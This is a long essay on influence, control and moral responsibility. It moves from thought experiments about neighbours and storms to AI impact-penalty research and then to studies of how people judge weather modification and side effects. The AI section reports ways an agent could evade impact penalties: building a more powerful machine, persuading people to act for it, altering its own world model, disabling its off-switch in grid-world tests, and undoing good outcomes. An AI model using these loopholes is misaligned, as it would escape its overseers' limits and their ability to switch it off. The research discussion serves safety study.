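A calculation shows when somebody's behaviour reveals such a preference. Suppose three neighbours have the same values, and each regards a hurricane destroying a certain city as a $10 billion loss and an evening with the fan on as worth $1.

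Nora has no influence. The storm reached the coast yesterday, but she has not heard the news, so she thinks there is a 50% chance that it hit the city. Ian has influence but no foresight. Next month's storm will hit the city if his fan is at one setting and miss it at the other, but he has no idea which. Carla has control. She is in Ian's position, except that a perfect forecaster has told her that the storm will hit if she runs the fan and miss if she does not.

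Write L for the loss that the neighbour sees in the destruction of the city. The value of running the fan instead of leaving it off is

$1 + [P(hit | off) − P(hit | on)] × L.

| Neighbour | Chance of a hit with fan on | Chance of a hit with fan off | Value of running the fan if L = $10 billion | Value of running the fan if L = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora (no influence) | 50% | 50% | $1 | $1 |
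| Ian (influence without foresight) | 50% | 50% | $1 | $1 |
| Carla (control) | 100% | 0% | −$9,999,999,999 | $1 |

Nora and Ian run their fans, exactly as they would if they cared nothing for the city. An observer who thinks there is a 50% chance that Ian cares should still think so after seeing him run the fan, because he would have run it either way. The observer can learn only from Carla's choice. She leaves her fan off on a hot evening, which shows that she minds the loss and puts it at more than $1, but not how much more. To find that out, someone would have to make the fan more valuable to her.

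Real people are often somewhere between Ian and Carla. If running the fan raises the chance of a hit by an amount Δ, someone who runs it for a benefit of $1 reveals only that

L < $1/Δ.

If Δ is a tenth of a percentage point, the person values the city at less than $1,000, which is close to indifference. If Δ is one in a billion, they may value it at up to $1 billion. This upper limit grows without bound as Δ approaches zero, so ignoring a storm they cannot foreseeably affect is not evidence that they are indifferent to the city.

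Ian could also reveal his preference by trying to get a forecast like Carla's. Without a forecast, he expects a loss of $5 billion whatever he does. With one, he could always choose the safe setting, which would mean a hot evening half the time, so a forecast is worth $5 billion minus 50 cents to him. If he were indifferent to the city, he would pay nothing for the forecast. Spending on research into steering storms is therefore some evidence that people mind where storms go. Spending on ordinary forecasts is weaker evidence, because people also use those to get out of a storm's way.

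### Obligation and luck

Many philosophers accept the principle that "ought" implies "can", which they associate with Immanuel Kant. It means that a person has no obligation to do something they are unable to do. For example, nobody has a duty to save a city from a storm that has already passed.

Ian's case depends on what "can" means. He is able to turn the switch either way, and one setting will save the city. In 1997 Frances Howard-Snyder discussed a chess novice who is told to beat the champion Anatoly Karpov. The novice is physically able to make a series of legal moves that would win the game, but nobody would say that the novice can beat Karpov. In the same sense, Ian cannot save the city. The ability that matters for obligation is closer to control than to influence.

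People can be to blame even when they are unable to act. In 1984 Sinnott-Armstrong described a man, Adams, who promises to meet Brown at six but deliberately goes to the cinema, and by six is too far away to get there in time. It still sounds right to say that Adams ought to be there. Defenders of the principle that "ought" implies "can" can reply that Adams did wrong earlier, when he could still have kept his promise. On either view, Ian could not excuse himself by throwing away a forecast unread.

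A person can even be to blame for an outcome they did not influence. A *Book Review* of Frankfurt's collected essays summarises his argument that people are responsible for what they do because they willed it, even if they could not have done otherwise. Suppose Carla runs her fan because she hates the city and wants to destroy it, and another enemy of the city would have run the fan if she had not. The storm would have come anyway, so by the definition used here Carla did not influence whether it hit. She is still to blame, because she carried out a plan to destroy the city.

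In *Moral Luck* (1979), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel examined the principle that people should not be judged for what is beyond their control. Most people accept this principle when they hear it but do not judge by it. If two drunk drivers swerve onto the pavement and one kills a pedestrian who happens to be there while the other hits nobody, most people blame the first driver far more, even though both behaved in the same way. Nagel added that luck also affects people's character and the situations they face, so applying the principle strictly would leave almost nothing to judge.

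Accepting moral luck doesn't give us a reason to blame Ian if the storm destroys the city. The drunk driver was at fault before reaching the pavement, for making an accident more likely, and bad luck made that fault seem worse. Ian did nothing to make a hit more likely on the evidence he had, so he had no fault for bad luck to make worse.

Someone who causes harm without meaning to may still feel terrible if he learns what happened. The British philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own and feels a kind of regret that no bystander would. Aristotle had used regret to classify acts done in ignorance of the particular facts, such as when a man lets off a catapult while only meaning to show how it works. Aristotle says that the man acted involuntarily if he is sorry afterwards, and calls the act merely "not voluntary" if he is not.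 The man didn't intend the harm in either case, but if he regrets it, his regret shows that he minds what happened and reveals what he values, even though he no longer has any control.

### How growing power creates duties

If obligation depends on control, new technology can give people new obligations while their values stay the same. The philosopher Hans Jonas built an ethics on this idea in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979).

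Jonas argued that earlier moral thinkers could concentrate on how people treated their neighbours because people could then do little lasting damage to nature. Modern technology has since made the whole biosphere vulnerable, through effects that accumulate and may be irreversible. For Jonas, people are responsible for what is vulnerable to their power, as parents are for a newborn child. He concluded that they must act in ways that allow genuine human life to continue on Earth, and that their responsibility extends to nature.

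The example of the child shows that Jonas did not think power makes things valuable. A baby alone in a burning house matters even if nobody can reach it. When somebody arrives with a ladder, the baby's life is worth no more than before, but that person now ought to save it.

Jonas worried that people's power grows faster than their ability to predict its results. He concluded that people have a duty to find out what their technology will do, and that when predictions conflict, they should give more weight to the bad ones than to the good.

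The rule about bad predictions doesn't help Ian, because his prediction is equally bad for each setting of the switch. It works better for greenhouse gases, whose effects tend in a known direction. If a reliable forecast becomes available at a reasonable price, the duty to find out does apply to Ian. Once he had the forecast, he would be in Carla's position, and running the fan at the wrong setting would be monstrous, even though he would care about the city no more than he did before.

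Aristotle's examples, droughts and rains, have begun to change in this way. No Athenian had reason to deliberate about how to cause rain, but an official with a fleet of cloud-seeding aircraft does. Ancient sailors disturbed the atmosphere as surely as Ian does, but the official's effect on the weather, though small, is foreseeable.

### What people would not mind even with full control

The best test of whether people are indifferent to something is to give them control of it. For most of history, for example, parents could not choose the sex of a child. Ultrasound scans then made it possible to abort a fetus of the unwanted sex, and by 1990 about 116 boys were born in South Korea for every 100 girls, compared with the usual 105 or so. Many parents had already shown that they cared by having more children until they had a son, which was the nearest they could get to control.

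By 2007 South Korea's sex ratio at birth had fallen to about 106 boys per 100 girls, although parents could still get scans. A 1987 law forbidding doctors to reveal the sex of a fetus may have contributed, but researchers attribute much of the decline to a weakening preference for sons. Control over a child's sex let parents act on that preference but did not stop it from weakening.

Nobody has full control of the weather or the planets, so the rest of this question can only be explored through a thought experiment. If people had a dial that set next month's weather in every detail, without effort or expense, they would certainly use it to keep hurricanes away from cities. It is harder to say whether they would swap a cloudy Tuesday with a sunny Wednesday. A couple getting married on Tuesday would want the swap, and a couple getting married on Wednesday would object. If such preferences balanced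 across a whole country, a planner might have no reason to use the dial, even though people would still mind which day was sunny.

Using the dial would not always show that someone cared, either. A person might remove a small cloud the way Frankfurt's diner flicks away a crumb, then immediately forget about it.

People can also easily mistake an inability to compare two outcomes for indifference. Philosophers distinguish them by adding a small bonus to one side. Someone who is indifferent between two identical tins of soup will take whichever comes with a penny. Someone who cannot decide between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician is not indifferent between the careers, because adding a penny to one would not make them choose it.

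People would probably remain indifferent to some outcomes even if they could fully control them. Most people would probably accept a dollar to have the Earth a million kilometres further along its orbit on some date 200 million years from now, as long as this didn't affect the climate or anything living on Earth. They would also accept a dollar to rearrange the clouds over an empty stretch of ocean, if nothing else changed. A couple might even accept a dollar to conceive one of two equally promising children instead of the other.

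Very few people would accept a dollar to move a deadly storm from one town to another of the same size, even though the change preserves the pattern. They might refuse because they think the outcome is worse, or because they object to causing it. To tell which, we can ask whether they would pay a dollar to stop the storm from making the same move by itself. Someone who would refuse both offers may well be indifferent to which town the storm hits and object only to being the one who chooses.

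## Measures of impact for artificial agents

A person who refuses to move a deadly storm from one town to another has had a lifetime to learn what matters to people. An AI that pursues a goal written as a formula has only the formula, and its designers cannot list everything it should leave alone. Some researchers have therefore looked for a general penalty on changing the world, which would also protect things the designers forgot to mention.

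Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave the example of an AI whose goal is to filter spam from one email account. A weak AI would sort the messages. An extremely powerful one might shut down the internet, because that also stops the spam. Its designers could forbid this, but the more the AI can do, the more they would have to forbid. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested giving it this goal instead:

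U = u − μR.

Here u is the score for the task, R measures how much the AI changes the world, and μ sets how heavily that change counts. Suppose that shutting down the internet earns the full 10 points for stopping spam but has an impact of 50, while careful sorting earns 9 points and has an impact of 0.1. If μ is 1, the shutdown scores −40 overall and sorting scores 8.9, so the AI chooses sorting. To use the formula, a designer has to choose a baseline (the course of events to compare the results with) and a way to measure the difference.

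### Comparing probabilities

Armstrong and Levinstein used as their baseline a world in which the AI failed to turn on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagined sending the "on" signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal arrives, and ¬X is the event that it does not.

They then proposed describing the world by millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Nobody has to care about these facts. The hope is that an AI could not take over the world without disturbing some of them. Two worlds that differ only in details missing from the list, such as the positions of single atoms, count as the same. If V stands for one complete set of values for all the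 facts, the impact is

R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|,

the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any such set.

R compares probabilities, so chaotic effects need not raise it. Armstrong and Levinstein imagined an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly as a result, and Alice wins. They thought this should count as low impact, because many trivial things could have swung such an election. Before breakfast, Alice's chance of winning was about 50% whatever the AI served. If the result were the only fact on the list, the apricots would give an R of 0, while forging enough votes to raise her chance to 99% would give 0.49. For the same reason, someone who runs a fan with no forecast of its effect on the weather gets no penalty.

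Taken literally, however, the formula lets a catastrophe through. Suppose the list contains one fact about whether humanity survives and 100 others that behave like tosses of a fair coin. Without the AI everyone lives, and with it everyone dies. Because of the coins, no complete set of values ever has a probability above 2^-100, so no probability can change by more than that, and R is less than 10^-30. Adding more facts of this kind makes it smaller still. Armstrong and Levinstein mentioned that softer versions of the formula might work, and one simple repair is to add up the differences instead of taking the largest:

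R = ½ Σ |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|.

This gives 1, the highest possible value, if the AI kills everyone, and still gives 0 for the apricots.

Armstrong and Levinstein also considered measuring impact by how hard it is to detect. A person who lived in nineteenth-century London and left no surviving trace probably had very little impact. A perfect observer might always find some trace of an AI, so they proposed measuring how much randomly chosen evidence from the future an observer would need to tell, at ten-to-one odds, whether the AI had been on.

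A heavy penalty also stops an AI from doing good. If an asteroid were heading for the Earth, a low-impact AI would refuse to aim a laser to deflect it, because saving everyone is an enormous change. The paper's workaround uses two AIs, each of which reasons as if the other were switched off. One calculates the laser's horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each expects the laser to miss without the other coordinate, so it treats its own answer as harmless. With both coordinates, the laser hits the asteroid.

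A simpler plan is to start with a very large μ and lower it until the AI does something. Armstrong and Levinstein thought this unsafe because the AI might do nothing for a million steps, and the next step might skip the useful range and make it dangerous.

### Venus as a warning sign

*Low impact versus low side effects* (Armstrong, 2017) distinguishes penalties meant to prevent harmful side effects from penalties meant to keep an AI's overall impact low. Suppose an AI warms Venus by one degree while working on a cure for cancer. People would gladly accept slightly different weather on Venus in exchange for the cure, so the side effect is nothing to worry about. But designers who wanted the AI to have little effect on anything would be horrified, because only an immensely powerful AI could affect something so massive and far away. Heating the atmosphere of Venus by one degree takes about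 5 × 10^23 joules, roughly as much energy as humanity uses in 800 years.

A designer can therefore give the temperature of Venus a large weight without caring about Venus, just as people install smoke detectors because they fear fire.

A good warning sign is something that rarely happens by accident. A change in the Earth's position on its orbit 200 million years from now, or in the dates of next month's storms, would be a poor sign because almost any act causes one. A sudden change in the number of hurricanes each year would be much better, because an ordinary act doesn't change the overall pattern.

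Armstrong also noted that an AI can always reach the low-impact baseline by doing nothing, but may be unable to reach a baseline used to limit side effects. That baseline might be an ideal world with no cancer and no harm from the cure. An AI that can't reach it has to choose between ways of falling short. It might take control of everybody's brain, accept a small penalty for the metal in people's heads, and use its control to keep everything else close to the ideal.

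### When every act already changes the weather

Many proposals compare what happens after an act with what would have happened otherwise, without using probabilities. This method fails badly in a chaotic world. Suppose an AI measures how much its act changes the weather, and that after a month the change from any act has grown to its limit of 100 units. The AI can earn 5 points by knocking an apple off a table, or 5.1 by running a fan that steers a hurricane so that the apple falls. Both acts change the weather by 100 units, so a penalty based on that change would not deter the AI from steering the hurricane.

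| Weight on impact (μ) | Do nothing | Knock the apple off | Steer the hurricane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −95 | −94.9 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 4 | 4.1 |

The AI does nothing under the heavier weight and steers the hurricane under the lighter one. The weather was going to differ by 100 units anyway, so the disaster adds nothing to the penalty.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, described the same dilemma, in which a penalty in a chaotic environment tends either to stop the agent from acting or to regulate it too little. The incentive to do nothing grows as the agent gets better at predicting the detailed results of its actions, which supports Slepnev's remark that an AI able to reason through chaos has a harder task than a person. They recommended comparing probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein had suggested,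 but at the time knew of no working method for doing so.

Using probabilities solves the problem of the apple, because knocking it off the table doesn't change the city's risk of a hurricane, while steering the storm raises that risk. But the penalty then depends on what the AI predicts, and Naiff and Goel point out that this gives the AI an incentive to alter its own model of the world so that its impact looks low. Ian, the neighbour whose fan decides where a storm goes, would be doing something similar if he threw away the forecast without reading it.

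A penalty meant to make an agent leave things alone could also give it a reason to control them. For example, the agent could lower its score by building a machine that holds the weather to a fixed course. It would be penalized once for the machine, but its later acts would no longer disturb the weather. At the extreme, an AI might spread across the galaxy to keep every star as close as possible to where it would otherwise have been.

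Sometimes the problem is that a larger side effect does less harm than a smaller one. Lindner and colleagues imagined an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each tonne of waste. Suppose one reaction releases 10 tonnes of poison and another releases 50 tonnes of oxygen for the same output. The AI will choose the reaction that releases poison. A larger penalty may make it shut the plant, but no penalty per tonne will make it choose the one that releases oxygen.

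### Choosing what to compare with

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses small grid worlds to show how a bad baseline leads to bad behaviour. The agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 rounds. The researchers averaged the results over 20 runs and scaled the scores so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired behaviour.

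In one test world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer. The agent has to reach a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. When the researchers penalised differences from the starting state, most versions of the agent removed the sushi and scored 0, because the customer eating the sushi counts as an irreversible change.

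In another world, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Here the researchers used a different baseline, in which the agent had never acted. The vase breaks in that baseline, so several versions of the agent took it off, collected the reward and put it back to break. An agent that cured cancer might similarly kill enough people to return the death rate to what it would have been without the cure.

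Comparing each act with doing nothing at that moment prevented both kinds of behaviour. The penalty for each act applies only once, so the agent gains nothing by undoing the act later. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on the belt, the agent also has to simulate what follows.

This baseline has weaknesses too. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't remove the penalty, so the penalty gives it no reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues discuss an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing would cause a crash. They point out that the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have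 spilled it anyway.

### From distance to ability

Krakovna and colleagues measured impact by what the agent can still bring about. Write A(x; y) for how easily an agent in state x of the world can reach state y, from 0 if it never can to 1 if it is already there. If s is the actual state, s′ the baseline state and N the number of possible states, the impact is

d = (1/N) Σ max(A(s′; y) − A(s; y), 0),

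where the sum runs over every state y. They called this relative reachability. It is the average loss of access to states of the world, and gains count as zero.

One test of relative reachability uses a world where a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good, and a slightly longer route pushes it aside. A cruder measure, which depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives the full penalty in both cases, and agents that used it scored 0. Agents that used relative reachability scored close to 1, because it gives a larger penalty for pushing the box into the corner, which rules out many more future states.

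Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced states with goals. Write Q_i(s, a) for how well the agent could achieve goal i if it did act a now and then pursued that goal as well as it could, and ∅ for doing nothing. The penalty is

Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅).

The agent multiplies this penalty by a weight λ and subtracts the result from its task score. Suppose a garden robot has three extra goals, with these scores for how well it could achieve each.

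| Act | Paint the fence | Fetch water | Reach the town | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Scramble stars that nobody can ever reach | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Burn the only bridge to the town | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 / 2.4 = 0.25 |
| Build a fast road to the town | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.3 / 2.4 = 0.125 |

Scrambling the stars is by far the largest physical change, but it scores zero because the robot can still do everything it could do before.

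Relative reachability gives a different result if the description of the world includes the stars. Suppose the robot could have arranged the garden in 1,000 ways under the old sky. After the scrambling, it can still arrange the garden in 1,000 ways, but only under a new sky, so it has lost access to every state it could have reached. The formula therefore gives the largest possible penalty, and the same penalty would apply to a fan once it had permanently changed the weather. A designer could leave the sky out of the description, but that would require deciding that the sky does not matter.

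The road example shows that attainable utility preservation penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included the penalty on gains so that people could switch the agent off. An agent that is off can achieve nothing, so avoiding shutdown preserves its abilities, and a penalty on losses alone would never discourage that.

They also drew the goals at random, which makes the method easier to use and may help with chaos. Suppose an agent can reach 1,000 states and a goal gives each one a random score between 0 and 1. The best score will average 0.999. If a change in the weather replaces all 1,000 states with another 1,000, the best score will still average 0.999 and will typically change by about a thousandth. But if the agent loses every state except one, its best score drops to 0.5 on average. The best score on a random goal of this kind depends mostly on how many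 options the agent has, so changes that preserve the overall pattern would have little effect on it.

### Whether impact happens to agents

The example of the stars comes from a series of illustrated essays by Alexander Turner. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2019), argued that researchers had been asking how different the world is, when they should have asked how much the difference matters to somebody. In Turner's view, impact happens to agents, because an event matters to them when it changes their ability to get what they want. For example, a $20,000 bonus feels just as important even to somebody who has forgotten what everything is made of.

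A person's attainable utility is the value of the best future they can still bring about, and events outside their control can change it. If a storm that nobody could have stopped destroys a city, the city is missing from every future still open to them, so their attainable utility falls by whatever the city was worth to them. Using this measure therefore does not imply that people value only what they can influence.

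In a comment on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Kaj Sotala tested the claim by imagining a pile of money on the Moon. Moving it to Alpha Centauri would make no practical difference, because nobody could spend it in either place. This reasoning works for money, which is useful only to someone who can get at it, but it would fail for a friend stranded permanently on the Moon, because people on Earth would still want her to be well.

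Ricardo Meneghin doubted that scrambling the stars is a large change. Only an infinitely powerful computer could compare two complete descriptions of the universe. A useful agent has a simpler picture that already gives little weight to irrelevant details, so Meneghin thought that distance between states in this picture might measure impact well enough. But the agent's picture would emphasise what is useful for its own goals. A mining robot, for example, might represent every seam of ore in detail but a village above it only as an obstacle.

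The most serious objection is that attainable utility preservation protects only the AI's own abilities. A hurricane that kills strangers across the ocean does not affect how well the garden robot can paint, fetch water or reach the town, so it scores zero, for the same reason as the stars. The designers could add the goal of keeping those strangers alive, but then they would be starting to list human values, which the method was supposed to avoid.

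Another commenter, riceissa, raised a similar worry that an AI would need a detailed understanding of what people want in order to judge whether an act is a big deal for them. Matthew Barnett replied that the understanding could be rough, because an AI that maximises a slightly wrong goal may cause a catastrophe, but one that uses slightly wrong goals only to measure its impact probably won't. Turner agreed and added that the essays were meant to explain why people find things important, and had not yet proposed what to build.

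An AI that protected people's abilities would also need to distinguish those abilities from people's beliefs about them. In an example from the same discussion, somebody is about to drive off a cliff and will realise it if they keep thinking. Realising this would lower their estimate of what they can achieve, so an AI that protected the estimate would distract them.

Armstrong found a further loophole, which Naiff and Goel summarise. The formula measures only what the agent itself can do, so the agent could build a second, far more powerful machine without changing its own abilities. This would avoid a penalty on gaining ability, but not a penalty on losing it. Persuading a person to act on the agent's behalf would work just as well. Gains in power also undermine relative reachability, since a sufficiently powerful agent could do enormous damage and still be able to reach almost any state.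 Lists of facts about the world, like the one that includes the air pressure in Dhaka, do not have the loophole, because a change to those facts counts whichever machine causes it.

### Tests in small worlds

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested their method in five grid worlds. In each, an agent could complete a simple task but might also do something its designers did not want: push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its own off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or block a pallet on its way to somebody. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 2 for the unwanted act, but it never saw the penalty.

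The agents used 6,000 practice rounds to learn how well they could achieve 30 random goals. Most then planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of their world. The table shows which unwanted acts each version avoided.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, compared with never acting | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
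| Attainable utility, compared with the starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility, compared with never acting | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full attainable utility preservation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the full method passed all five tests. A simpler version that could not plan ahead failed the off-switch test because it did not account for the delayed effect of disabling the switch. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass too if it used their baseline and penalised gains, so the results support those two choices more than they support measuring impact by goals instead of states.

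They found that as few as five random goals were enough to prevent side effects. This suggests that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together, at least in a small grid world. The result is weaker evidence about the real world, where destroying a rare orchid may affect only one goal out of a billion.

Later researchers moved to larger environments. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a set of tests based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. Changing a single cell can disrupt a whole pattern. The paper described side effects as a large, unsolved problem and said that both relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed more work before they could handle large, changing worlds.

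*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks. Preserving the ability to achieve a single random goal was enough for the agent to complete its task and avoid many side effects, with a modest loss in performance.

SafeLife resembles the weather more than a conveyor belt does, because small disturbances can spread. But its designers had already decided which patterns an agent should leave alone, so a good score does not show that an agent could distinguish a change in next month's clouds from a hurricane heading for a city.

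### Preserving people's power

More recent work measures people's abilities instead of the AI's. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) defines a person's power as the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, and proposes an AI that tends to choose actions that increase it. The AI does not need to know which goals people have, because the measure covers any outcome someone might want to bring about. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) extends the idea to populations, combining power across people and over time in a way intended to be fair.

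This answers the objection about the strangers across the ocean, since a hurricane that destroys their homes reduces their power. It also works for ordinary chaotic effects, since switching on a fan without a forecast of its effects doesn't change anyone's expected power.

Measuring impact is harder in the case of the *Alma* and the *Bess*, the fishing boats whose crews' lives depend on the date of a storm. If an AI with a perfect forecast looks only at people's total power, it assigns no penalty to running the fan, because the total is the same whichever crew drowns. If it instead adds up the size of the change in each sailor's power, it counts five large losses and five large gains, and leaves the fan off. Choosing between these formulas therefore means taking a side in the dispute over whether victims have separate complaints.

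Measures of power can also miss the harm when one option replaces another. Krakovna and colleagues made this point about empowerment, an older measure of how many different outcomes an agent can reliably bring about. If an agent destroys one object and puts another in its place, the number of possible outcomes may stay the same. If a car park replaced a town's library, the town might have as many options as before, but its readers would be worse off.

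*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable utility penalty so that weaker overseers can restrain a stronger language-model agent, and tests it on code editing and text games. Neither setting includes anything like weather. No agent in these experiments, from the sushi belt to the code edits, had to distinguish a harmless chaotic change from a harmful one.

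### How much of human values an agent needs

Everyone in this debate now accepts that a safe AI needs some information about what people value, but they disagree about how much. Armstrong thinks it needs nearly all of that information, because an AI that can make a cup of tea without doing anything terrible must already have information about which trade-offs people would accept. He concluded that "very little remains to define full alignment".

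Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that Armstrong's argument supports a much weaker conclusion. Any highly intelligent AI will know something about human values, and even GPT-3, a language model from 2020, knew a great deal. Shah thought the AI only has to behave as a well-motivated personal assistant would. Armstrong asked what such an AI should do if its actions will determine which of two new AI designs people deploy, when either would put the world in an unfamiliar situation. Shah answered that it should explain both options to the person it assists and ask which they prefer. If their answer depends on the order of the questions, it should ask how they want the questions put.

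Steven Byrnes made a similar case using the example of Alice, who hires an assistant. If she says, "Help me, but do nothing when you are in doubt," the assistant can manage by watching her and asking questions. The job is far harder, and a small mistake could be disastrous, if she wants the assistant to work out exactly what she would prefer in every possible situation and pursue it without limit. Byrnes thinks an AI could learn what people generally find acceptable by watching many videos, and that more complicated norms would require more videos but would be no harder to make the AI follow.

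The AI Byrnes describes would act only if it was very confident that an act was neither destructive nor unwelcome to its supervisor, and would otherwise do nothing or ask. People would therefore have to keep it away from jobs in which hesitation is dangerous, such as driving a car, and stop it from wording its questions to steer the answers. Another commenter objected that an AI searching for plans that meet written criteria will tend to find plans that meet them on a technicality.

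Asking also takes people's time. Suppose ten people check an AI's plans, each making up to 40 quick checks a day. If the AI sends them a thousand questions and the one about the dangerous plan is last, they will not reach it that day. The AI therefore needs a way to rank its questions, and a rough measure of impact might be good enough for that even if it is too crude to use as a penalty. If one large change in a hundred turns out to be important, the AI can give each large change a 1% chance of being important until it learns more.

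Shah and Byrnes have the stronger argument about the orbits. An AI needs to know very little about human values to realise that people would not want it to kill everyone to put the planets back, and it could ask if it was unsure. Armstrong's position is stronger when people have no settled answer. If an AI could foresee which storms each of its acts would cause, its supervisor would have to choose between the *Alma* and the *Bess*, and the two crews would give opposite advice.

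An AI might also learn what people value without asking them. In 2019, Shah and colleagues proposed inferring it from how people have already arranged the world. For example, an unbroken vase in a busy corridor suggests that people have been careful to walk around it. But this works only for things people could have arranged differently. It can't show whether people mind what happens to the clouds above the building, so somebody would have to ask them.

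## How people judge those who alter the weather

Florida residents have good reason to care where storms go. Around 2011, when the US government was funding research into weakening hurricanes, Kelly Klima of Carnegie Mellon University asked ten of them in interviews, and then 157 in an online survey, how they would feel about it. *Does Tropical Cyclone Modification Make Sense?* (Klima, 2011) describes this work, and *Public Perceptions of Hurricane Modification* (Klima, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2012) reports the main findings.

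Nine in ten respondents had been through a hurricane. Respondents were richer and better educated than most Floridians and had volunteered in return for a $20 gift certificate, so the results may not hold for the whole state.

### A hurricane that changes course

The respondents read short stories in which scientists had tried to change a hurricane. The stories differed in whether forecasters had expected the storm to hit the respondent's own area and in how much damage it did. Respondents then rated their feelings from 0 to 6.

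| What the storm did after the scientists' attempt | Anger at the scientists | Happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the respondent's area as forecast, with less damage than forecast | 1.03 | 3.71 |
| Hit as forecast, with the damage forecast | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| Hit as forecast, with more damage | 2.89 | 0.63 |
| Hit the area unexpectedly, with less damage | 1.88 | 2.17 |
| Hit unexpectedly, with the damage forecast | 3.06 | 0.61 |
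| Hit unexpectedly, with more damage | 3.48 | 0.51 |
| Hit someone else | 1.86 | 1.80 |

A change of course alone raised anger from 1.75 to 3.06. More damage also raised anger, even though the scientists had made the same kind of attempt each time. People similarly blame a drunk driver more if he happens to hit a pedestrian. But the average rating was only 2.36, so most of this anger was fairly mild.

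The stories described an attempt and an outcome, and respondents had to decide whether the attempt had caused the outcome. The interviews suggest how they decided. All ten interviewees said that forecasts go wrong because nobody can predict nature. But when Klima described a failed attempt to change a storm, none suggested that the storm might have changed by itself. They assumed that the scientists had steered it, even though Klima had already raised the possibility of weakening the wind without changing the storm's path.

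The survey respondents also doubted that anyone could do what the scientists were attempting. When rating ways to reduce damage from the strongest hurricanes, they gave a government attempt to change the storm 2.70 out of 6, slightly below a spray that kills mould. The most sceptical respondents tended to be a little angrier at the scientists, as did those who most strongly agreed that forecasts are uncertain. Klima had expected uncertainty to make people more forgiving, because it is harder to blame somebody for an outcome that may be due to chance.

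One explanation Klima offers is that people who think hurricanes are too powerful to control are less forgiving of anyone who tries. If so, they were blaming the scientists for recklessness, which doesn't require control. Hans Jonas would have sympathised, since he thought people had a duty to find out what their technology would do. But the link was weak, and anger may instead have made people more suspicious of forecasts.

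People were more favourable when they knew the purpose of the attempt. Their fear fell from 2.70 to 1.62 when Klima specified that it would reduce the wind speed, instead of leaving its effect open. Klima suspects that they had otherwise imagined a change of path.

### The chairman who does not care

The philosopher Joshua Knobe ran the best-known experiments on how people judge side effects. For *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* (2003), he approached 78 people in a Manhattan park and gave each of them one of two stories. In both, a company chairman hears that a new programme will raise profits and also affect the environment, harming it in one story and helping it in the other. He replies that he does not care at all about the environment and starts the programme.

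Among people who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read about the benefit said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe found the same pattern with 42 people and a story about a lieutenant who sends his men up a hill without caring whether this puts them in the line of fire or takes them out of it. Across both experiments, people gave the harmful agents an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 for praise.

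Later studies have replicated the result. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists two successful repeats from 2018, one with a somewhat larger effect than Knobe's. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) gave the chairman's story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. The gap was wider still, with 90.5% calling the harm intentional and 7.5% calling the help intentional. It was smaller among first-generation immigrants and larger among managers, but personality made no clear difference.

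The chairman claims to be indifferent to a large side effect, as Armstrong says nearly everyone is about the weather. His attitude is the same in both stories, but people judge it very differently. Cova discusses an explanation by Knobe and the philosopher Philip Pettit, who suggest that we expect people to be reluctant to do harm. An indifferent person fails to meet that expectation when the effect is bad, but hardly anyone expects people to be reluctant to do good.

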